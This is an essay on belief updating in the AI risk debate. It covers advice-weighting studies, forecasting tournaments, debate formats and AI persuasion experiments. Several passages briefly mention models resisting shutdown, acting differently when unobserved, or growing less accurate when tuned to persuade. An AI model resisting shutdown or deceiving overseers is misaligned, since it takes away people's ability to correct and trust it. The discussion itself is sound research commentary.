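The students who had tried to be unbiased still rated the study they agreed with more highly, and became more convinced of their original view. Those who had considered the opposite result showed much less bias. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result. Asking people to be fair probably does little because most already think they are being fair. Imagining the opposite result makes them look for faults they would otherwise have missed.

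The method also works on experts. In an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, experts gave less weight to a misleading starting figure after listing arguments against it.

An AI pessimist who reads about a model resisting shutdown could ask whether the experiment would have seemed convincing if the model had shut down without resisting. An optimist could ask whether a reassuring test would have seemed convincing if it had gone the other way. Lord and colleagues' experiment is closer to the AI dispute than the experiment on dates, because it involved a political question on which people had strong views. But the experiment measured bias, and people can judge evidence less selectively without getting closer to the truth.

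### How much do people listen to others?

In a typical experiment on advice, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose you think the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser says 1830. If you change your answer to 1885, you have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's answer, which gives the advice a weight of 0.27. Averaging the two answers would give it a weight of 0.5 and produce 1867 or 1868, within two years of the correct answer, 1869.

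*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. In the first study, 25 students gave advice a weight of 0.29. The paper also found that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date historical events, then showed them estimates by other students, who were about as accurate as they were. When revising their answers, the students gave these estimates an average weight of only 0.27, but their average error still fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv calculated that increasing every weight by 0.17, to bring the average up to the best level, would have reduced the error by only another 3 to 6 percent. So the students got most of the available benefit from hearing one other opinion and moving a little towards it.

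*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39 percent of the way from their initial estimate to the adviser's, and 48 percent when the adviser seemed likely to be good. The true average may be lower, because the researchers found signs that studies showing smaller shifts were less likely to be published.

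Underrating advisers can't fully explain why people give advice too little weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and then see an artificial adviser's answer. On average, participants thought they were right 55 percent of the time and the advisers 56 percent. They still gave the advice a weight of only 0.36, although the equal weight view says to weigh a peer's judgement as heavily as one's own. A second group made similar mistakes even though the researchers told them their own accuracy and each adviser's. Participants also gave more weight to advisers who were generally more confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

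Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. This fits Wang and Du's finding in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur* (2018) that people take more advice on difficult questions, where they feel less confident. However, *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment in which neither Yaniv's explanation nor simple self-flattery adequately accounted for the results. Participants often averaged two other people's estimates, but ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own.

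The same formula gives very low weights for the 2023 collaboration between AI sceptics and concerned participants. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, about a fifth of the way to the sceptics' starting median of 0.1 percent. The sceptics' median moved less than a thousandth of the way in the other direction. The concerned group moved about 5 percent of the way and the sceptics about 3 percent on a scale that counts every doubling of the odds as an equal step, which better reflects changes in very small forecasts.

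The large gap between the groups may have made them less willing to change their views. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable half of the participants gave advice close to their own opinion a weight of 0.33 and advice far from it a weight of 0.17. Hearing from more people doesn't necessarily help either. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, so an optimist might react to eight worried researchers much as they would to two.

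People also have good reasons to move less than halfway. The participants in the 2023 collaboration already knew roughly what the other side believed, so they may have taken it into account in their starting forecasts. Jaquiery adds in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that people bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory, and in ordinary life trusting the wrong adviser can do serious harm. Some caution is reasonable in the AI dispute, where each side suspects the other of acting out of self-interest.

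### When should you average, and when should you choose?

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, argue that whether to average two people's judgements or rely on the better judge depends on how much the two differ in ability, how reliably you can tell who is better, and how far they rely on the same information.

Suppose two people's errors are independent and aren't biased in either direction. The better judge has an average squared error of 1. The worse judge's errors are typically twice as large, giving an average squared error of 4.

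| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Give the better judge 80% of the weight | 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8 |
| Always choose the better judge | 1 |
| Average the two estimates | (1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 1.25 |
| Choose the better judge 75% of the time | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 |

Choosing one judge beats averaging the two here only if you pick the better judge more than about 92 percent of the time. If the worse judge's squared error were less than three times the better judge's, averaging would beat even always choosing the better judge. Giving the better judge more weight works best, but you need to know how much better they are.

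In Soll and Larrick's experiments, people chose one of the two estimates nearly half the time and averaged only about a fifth of the time. Most would have done better by averaging more often.

This is a good argument for averaging when nobody knows who the better judge is, as with forecasts of AI catastrophe. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that both people make.

### Are open-minded people better forecasters?

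Forecasting tournaments test judgement on harder questions, including ones about wars, elections and treaties. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project. The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts, while less skilled forecasters tended either to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. Forecasters who updated often also scored higher on tests of open-mindedness.

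This doesn't show that updating more often makes someone a better forecaster. Frequent updaters also looked up more information, which could explain much of their success. The scoring also gives them an advantage, because a forecaster who never returns to a question is still scored on an old forecast while others use the latest news.

A randomized experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) report that the project randomly chose some forecasters to receive less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. The trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than the untrained ones in each of four years. The training covered several skills, including starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging different estimates, so the improvement can't be credited to humility alone.

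Psychologists use the term "intellectual humility" for recognising that your beliefs may be wrong. *Links between intellectual humility and acquiring knowledge* (Krumrei-Mancuso et al., 2020) studied 1,189 people and found that humbler people had more general knowledge and were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. But they also tended to underestimate how well they had done on a test of cognitive ability. These findings are correlations, so although humility may help people learn, learning more may also make them humble.

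Experiments show that people can become humbler, at least for a while. Porter and Schumann (2018), in *Intellectual humility and openness to the opposing view*, found that people who read that intelligence can grow became humbler and more willing to learn about opposing political views. Grossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Training for wisdom*, had people keep a diary for a month, and those who wrote about themselves in the third person came to reason more humbly about their conflicts with others. Neither experiment tested whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

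The 2026 experiment with the moving dots suggests that knowing which of your answers are likely to be wrong is a more important kind of humility than a general lack of confidence. The people whose confidence was a good guide to when they were right made the best use of advice. Someone who doubts every answer equally can't tell which ones most need a second opinion.

### What too much doubt costs

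A forecaster can be too humble. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.5² = 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster's answers to yes-or-no questions are right 70 percent of the time. If she says she is 70 percent confident in each answer, she is calibrated, meaning her confidence matches how often she is right. Her average score will be 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The table shows her average score at other confidence levels.

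| Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Suppose a forecaster gives 95 percent to predictions that come true 70 percent of the time. Lowering her confidence will improve her Brier score, on which lower is better, until she reaches 70 percent, and worsen it after that. At 95 percent she is so overconfident that she would score better by saying 50 percent to everything. But on average a calibrated forecaster scores better than someone who always says 50 percent, except on toss-ups. The difference is large for very unlikely events. If something happens 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 2 percent will average about 0.02, while one who says 50 percent will score 0.25.

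Doubt can also lead to false balance, in which people give weight to an opinion merely because someone holds it. In Yaniv's third study, a computer generated the "advice" by raising or lowering the participant's own answer by 15 to 75 years. People still moved about a third of the way towards it on average, and their error hardly changed, falling from 65.6 to 63.4 years. A second opinion helps only if it contains some information. In the AI dispute, a middle position that a commentator invents from two experts' views adds no information, so it shouldn't be averaged in as a third opinion.

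Delay can also do harm. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of a serious AI accident that a safety rule would prevent. If the regulator spends three years making sure, the chance of an accident in the meantime is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The same reasoning counts against delaying a useful medical AI for three years in case it is harmful. Waiting is worthwhile only if the regulator expects to learn something important enough to justify the risk. A second estimate takes only a few minutes, so lack of time is not a good reason to skip it.

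### From dates to extinction

Averaging two guesses at a date can give a better answer than either guess, because the true date may lie between them. This can't happen with two forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome counts as 100 or 0 percent, and both forecasts are on the same side of it. If the forecasts are 0.12 percent and 20 percent, one of them will always turn out closer to the outcome than their average.

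Averaging still has a small advantage over picking one of the two forecasts at random, as their Brier scores show.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.12% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| Forecast of 20% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Random choice between them, on average | 0.020 | 0.819 |
| Average forecast, 10.06% | 0.010 | 0.809 |

Averaging the two forecasts beats choosing one at random by about 0.01, whatever happens. That is a reason for an outsider with no idea whom to trust to average them, but a weaker reason for a sceptic or a concerned participant, who thinks one forecast is better supported.

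A bigger difficulty is that nobody can check whether doubt has improved a forecast of catastrophe. Herzog and Hertwig could look up 40 dates and see whose estimates had improved. Even 100 technologies as dangerous as AI might not be enough to test a forecast of 1 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them did, and the survivors could easily conclude that the risk had been close to zero.

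The habit of looking for your own mistakes probably carries over to forecasts of extinction better than the size of the gains does. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 25 percent can both assume they are wrong, write down the most likely reason, and make a second estimate. They can also practise on questions about AI that resolve within a year or two and see whether second estimates improve their forecasts. A forecaster whose second estimates usually make those forecasts worse, as happened to about a quarter of the students in Basel, has little reason to expect the method to help with extinction.

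## How do the rules of a debate change the outcome?

People usually argue about AI in front of others, and the setting affects what they gain. A speaker on a stage gains by winning over the audience, while a forecaster who will be scored on accuracy gains by being right, even if that means adopting an opponent's estimate.

| Format | Whose mind is supposed to change | What success means |
|---|---|---|
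| Staged debate | The audience's | Winning votes |
| Talk with questions | The audience's | Convincing the listeners |
| Adversarial collaboration | The participants' | A test that both sides accept |
| Delphi panel | The panel members' | A better group estimate |
| Double crux | Both participants' | Finding the belief the dispute depends on |
| Forecasting team | Every member's | An accurate forecast |
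| Joint statement | Nobody's | Wording that everyone will sign |

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, two teams debated in a Toronto concert hall whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The audience would vote before and after the debate, and the winner would be the team that gained votes.

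Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed that AI was an existential threat, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell. That swing made them the winners, although about 64 percent of the voters still sided with their opponents.

The three-point shift was a net change, and people may have switched in both directions, so Munk Debates (2023) may have been wrong to write six days later that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinion. Suppose the teams were equally persuasive, and each converted 8.8 percent of the people who had started on the other side. Bengio and Tegmark would lose 5.9 points (8.8 percent of 67) and gain 2.9 (8.8 percent of 33). Nearly 9 percent of the audience would have changed their minds, and Bengio and Tegmark would have lost the debate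 only because they started with more supporters.

It's also possible that nobody changed their mind. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people voted later by email, and the number who did is unknown. If 57 percent of the sceptics replied but only 50 percent of the worried people did, support would appear to fall from 67 to 64 percent even if every opinion stayed the same. A commenter in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, wondered whether the change was within the margin of error. Even 400 randomly chosen replies would have had a margin of error of almost five points either way.

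A better count still wouldn't show what the audience believed about the risk. The motion gave no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent and someone who put it at 60 percent could both vote yes. The "no" votes also combined different views. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and expected engineers to keep it under control, while Mitchell doubted that it was coming in the foreseeable future. Spoken numbers are also easy to mishear. One written summary gave a debater's range of 10 to 50 percent as the chance of an existential catastrophe, but the debater corrected it in the LessWrong discussion, saying that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

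Another commenter in that discussion moved towards Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points the commenter already knew and agreed with. How far an audience moves therefore depends partly on which arguments it has heard before. A team whose best arguments are already famous may gain little by repeating them.

Taking part in a staged debate may make the speakers more certain of their positions. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or the language model GPT-4. In three of the four versions of the experiment, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. The exception was the version in which GPT-4 knew their age, politics and other personal details. Because the researchers had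 assigned the sides at random, this shift must have come from the role rather than from the merits of the case. Professional advocates on AI have spent years defending sides they chose themselves.

### An hour at Harvard

A talk followed by questions gives one side most of the speaking time. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

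Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after. Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

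| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing before.)

An hour at Harvard changed this audience's estimates by about as many percentage points as eight weeks of argument changed the concerned group's in the 2023 collaboration, though in the opposite direction. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale doesn't explain why the experts stayed put.

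A pessimist can explain this pattern by saying that the experts had considered these arguments long ago, so hearing them again gave them no reason to move. An optimist can say that newcomers were impressed because they didn't yet know the replies. Two of the ten experts moved down, which is too few to favour either explanation. A fairer test would give an optimist the same 13 minutes in front of a similar audience. If newcomers then moved 12 points the other way, they would mostly be following whoever spoke first.

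The event also had problems that would tend to exaggerate the effect. People chose to attend a talk about extinction, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Anyone who left early because they were unconvinced isn't in the results. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may still feel some pressure to give the answer the speaker hopes for. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when someone who had been surprised by it might have remembered knowing less than they really had. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes catastrophe sound more likely than it would without that condition.

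Soares had a stake in the result because he gave the talk, co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study, and heads an organisation that campaigns on the subject. This doesn't make the count wrong, and the paper lists most of these weaknesses. But an organisation has less reason to write up a talk that changed nobody's mind, so a single favourable result from the speaker's own event is weak evidence about such talks in general.

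### Why argue with other people at all?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) think arguing is a better way to find the truth than staged debates can make it look. In *Why do humans reason?*, they propose that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could convince others and avoid being convinced too easily themselves. They therefore expect people to be lazy and biased when defending their own view, because their listeners will point out the weak spots, but demanding when judging someone else's.

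In *The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016), Trouche and colleagues had participants solve logic problems and give their reasons. The researchers later showed them one of their own answers, with the reasons, as if it came from another participant. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when the answer was wrong.

Groups can also do much better than individuals on certain problems. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and you have to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9 percent of people working alone solved a puzzle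 of this kind, compared with 75 percent of small groups.

Mercier and Sperber's theory is a good reason for AI optimists and pessimists to keep talking, since each side should be better at finding the other's mistakes than its own. But nobody can demonstrate whether an AI in 2060 will resist being switched off, the way one person can demonstrate the answer to the card puzzle by explaining the 7. The theory also predicts that groups whose members already agree will reason poorly, because nobody in them has a reason to look for flaws. A safety organisation or an AI company that discusses the risk only among its own staff may become more confident without learning anything.

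### Agreeing on the test first

The main benefit of an adversarial collaboration is that the loser can't easily blame a method they helped choose. A neutral arbiter often settles disputes about the design or analyses the results.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark heard from 29 scholars in 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34 percent said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, and 24 percent said nobody had. The other 41 percent gave answers the researchers classed as complicated, often that each theory held under certain conditions. Nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would take part in another collaboration, nine of them only under particular circumstances.

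These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every respondent came from a project that was finished or nearly finished, so the figures leave out collaborations that collapsed in acrimony. The scholars also had new experimental results to consider, unlike the participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI.

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, both are equally rigid, or the extremes on both sides are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from all three camps. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and found only one that everyone considered fair, which was how much people change a belief when they see evidence for or against it. They tested this on 6,181 Americans.

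Conservatives and people with extreme views changed their beliefs slightly less than others did, by around one point on a scale from −100 to 100 for a typical difference in ideology. The researchers all accepted those numbers but didn't agree on how to interpret them. Some could read the result as support for the theory that conservatives are more rigid, because the pattern kept appearing, and others as support for the theory that the two sides are alike, because the difference was so small.

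Bowes and colleagues deliberately did not decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose an AI optimist and a pessimist also left this undecided when they agreed to test whether models resist shutdown, and the models resisted in 2 percent of trials. The pessimist might call this proof of the danger, and the optimist might call it a bug. They would be more likely to settle something if each had written down beforehand how results of 0, 2 and 20 percent would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

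AI can help with the preparation. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, took up a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted each camp's claims from the published exchange, identified the central disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers improved the designs and ran two of the experiments. People overestimated more when the group was also a local minority, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

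Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration that used no AI, so two good experiments may have produced the convergence without help from the models. An AI arbiter would also be a strange choice for a dispute about whether AI can be trusted, though both sides could check its list of claims against what they had written. AI can't supply an experiment on extinction, so the method suits the smaller questions that the larger one depends on, such as how models behave when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

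### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions on which experts had opinions but little data.

1. Each expert answers a question privately and gives reasons.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names. People with unusually high or low answers often have to explain them.
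3. Everyone answers again, and may keep or change their estimate.
4. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median.

Anonymity lets people change their minds without losing face and stops them from deferring to the most famous person on the panel. Everyone also answers before seeing the others' estimates, so the organiser has a record of their independent opinions, which would be lost if they spoke in turn.

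In an early application, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The highest answer was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody found out whether the final range was right.

Evidence on questions with known answers is more useful, and *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews it. Delphi panels were more accurate than an average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that simply talked in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these studies asked students about facts from almanacs, so they provide little evidence about how well experts forecast the distant future.

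A Delphi panel can also converge because people feel uncomfortable being outliers, which hides their disagreement without resolving it. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. They see the median of 5 percent, and in the next round they answer 0.5, 2, 5, 15 and 30. The median is still 5 percent and the range has shrunk by about half, but these numbers don't show whether the outliers learned something from a good argument or moved to avoid standing out. An organiser can check by asking everyone who changes their estimate which argument moved them.

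### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning skills, developed the double crux method for two people who disagree and both want to know who is right.

1. They state the disagreement precisely enough that they would know if it were settled.
2. Each lists the cruxes for their own view.
3. They compare lists until they find a belief that matters to both of them and on which they differ. This is the double crux.
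4. They investigate that belief instead of the original question, and repeat the process if necessary.

The method discourages people from attacking their opponent's weakest point. If a pessimist's opinion doesn't depend on a film-like killer-robot scenario, refuting that scenario wastes everyone's time.

But people can have a strong opinion without having any crux. A pessimist's estimate of 40 percent might come from ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 percent chance. If an optimist proves one route is impossible, the estimate falls only to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. No single route is a crux, so the optimist would have to win the same kind of argument many times. A double crux is easier to find if the routes have something in common, such as an AI with goals of its own.

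Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment comparing double crux with ordinary conversation, so the case for it rests on its logic and on reports from people who like it. The closest thing to a large trial is the 2023 collaboration on AI, whose participants spent weeks looking for cruxes. The best crux they found would have closed about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair. The search may still have been useful, because a pair who discover that no near-term question would bring them together learn why they keep disagreeing and can stop expecting next year's news to settle it.

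### Forecasting in teams

Members of a forecasting team usually make their own estimates first, then share their reasons and sources, question one another and revise. The organiser combines the individual forecasts, even if members still disagree, and scores them when the answer is known.

This method has the best evidence of the three. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in online teams. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that the teams were 23 percent more accurate in the first year. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to better forecasters choosing to work together.

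The teams had two advantages that a team working on AI catastrophe would lack. They received scores within months, so members could learn whose arguments to trust, and nobody gained anything by defending a bad forecast. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants also worked in teams, but the organisers couldn't score the forecasts for 2100, and the two sides barely changed their estimates.

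Methods that work on short-term questions can also give odd results on long-term ones. The Good Judgment Project's statisticians found that they could improve a team's average by pushing it away from 50 percent. This makes sense if members have different pieces of evidence, because together they know more than any of them alone. One simple way is to square the odds. An average of 70 percent, or odds of 2.33 to 1, becomes odds of 5.4 to 1, or 84 percent. But if a team gave AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, the same rule would cut it to 1 to 361, or 0.3 percent. That would be justified only if the members had independent evidence that catastrophe was unlikely, but most of them have read the same arguments.

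### What two rival camps could sign

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini later brought members of the two camps together, and in November he and these five writers published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply.

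| Subject | What all six accepted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI ability | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much high scores tell us about real jobs |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029, but if it came within a decade the world would not be normal | Whether to expect it in the early 2030s or not any time soon |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and developers need other defences as well | Whether those defences would hold against superhuman AI |
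| AI that automates AI research | A rapid, secret advance would be dangerous | Whether such an advance is possible, or the need for real-world data would slow it down |
| Policy | Governments should require openness and outside audits, and nobody should let today's AI control critical systems | How to respond if strong AGI seems close |

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised that they couldn't find any, though they still disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

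The rules of a joint statement favour agreement. Authors leave out or soften whatever one of them won't sign, so 11 points of agreement can't show how much the camps agree overall. The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, the number on which optimists and pessimists differ most. Nobody had to change their mind to sign it, since the authors mostly discovered that they already agreed. That discovery was still useful, because a legislator who had thought experts were hopelessly divided could now pass a law on audits or whistleblowers that both camps support.

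Agreement between rivals can make a forecast sound safer than it is. All six expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Only four months after that forecast, Kestin and Soares cited AI systems that had made novel contributions to theoretical physics. People helped with that work, so it doesn't strictly refute the forecast, but the forecast was clearly not a safe bet, even though two opposing camps agreed on it.

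Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the camps can simply settle on a middle position. They write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If one side expects AI to remove the obstacles to its own spread and the other expects the obstacles to hold, a date halfway between their forecasts may fit neither theory. The six authors proposed a more promising next step, developing measurements that would show early which future is arriving.

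### Changed minds and true beliefs

Recent experiments with AI show that persuaders can change minds for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, so a debate format that changes more minds is not necessarily better.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to persuade members of the British public by text. In one study, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies they thought they could defend best and spent about eight paid hours on research. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The debaters moved them 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI moved them about 12.9. In another study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations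 for a children's charity.

The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its lead over debaters coached with the help of the same AI. The policies were the same in both versions, so the case for them was equally true. Without those limits, the AI moved listeners about four points further because it could tell them more in the time available.

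Persuading people by telling them more can be fair, since a listener who learns more true facts should often change their view more, but the claims have to be accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

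Persuasion can also bring people closer to the truth. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and had a language model argue against it with evidence. Average confidence fell by ten points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by five for the other beliefs. Describing the model as an expert rather than an AI made no significant difference. The change was an improvement because there was good independent evidence that the beliefs were false. If a model moved people ten points on AI catastrophe, in either direction, we would have no similar assurance that they had moved closer to the truth.

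The organisers of a debate about AI could test how much the presentation matters by having the same model argue to half the audience that catastrophe is likely and to the other half that it is unlikely. The two arguments would have equal time and length, and fact-checkers from both sides would review the model's claims. If the first half raised its estimate of the risk by ten points and the second half lowered its estimate by ten, the organisers would learn how persuasive the model is but almost nothing about the risk.

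## Can events settle what arguments did not?

Unlike success in a debate, a forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on how persuasive the speaker is. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament that have come due show that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The two groups have since moved closer together on how capable AI will become, but there is much less evidence that they have done so on how dangerous it will be.

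### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
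| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

All four scores rose largely because language models improved quickly, so the results are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about three. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent gives 65 to 1, which is far too strong.

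The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, on which the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Its success gives some support to the sceptics' habit of expecting the world to stay much the same, but that habit failed on AI, the subject in dispute.

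Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of the risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The results therefore did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped they would. The test was weak, since only a few of the questions concerned AI and 38 questions give a noisy measure of anyone's skill. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

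### Forecasts since then

AI progress continued to outpace most forecasts in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies expected slightly more progress than occurred.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

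Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected AI to score 40 percent by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40.7 percent. The respondents did worst on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62 percent and AI reached 82 percent.

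Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This hedge was sensible at the time, but it turned out wrong because the faster trend continued.

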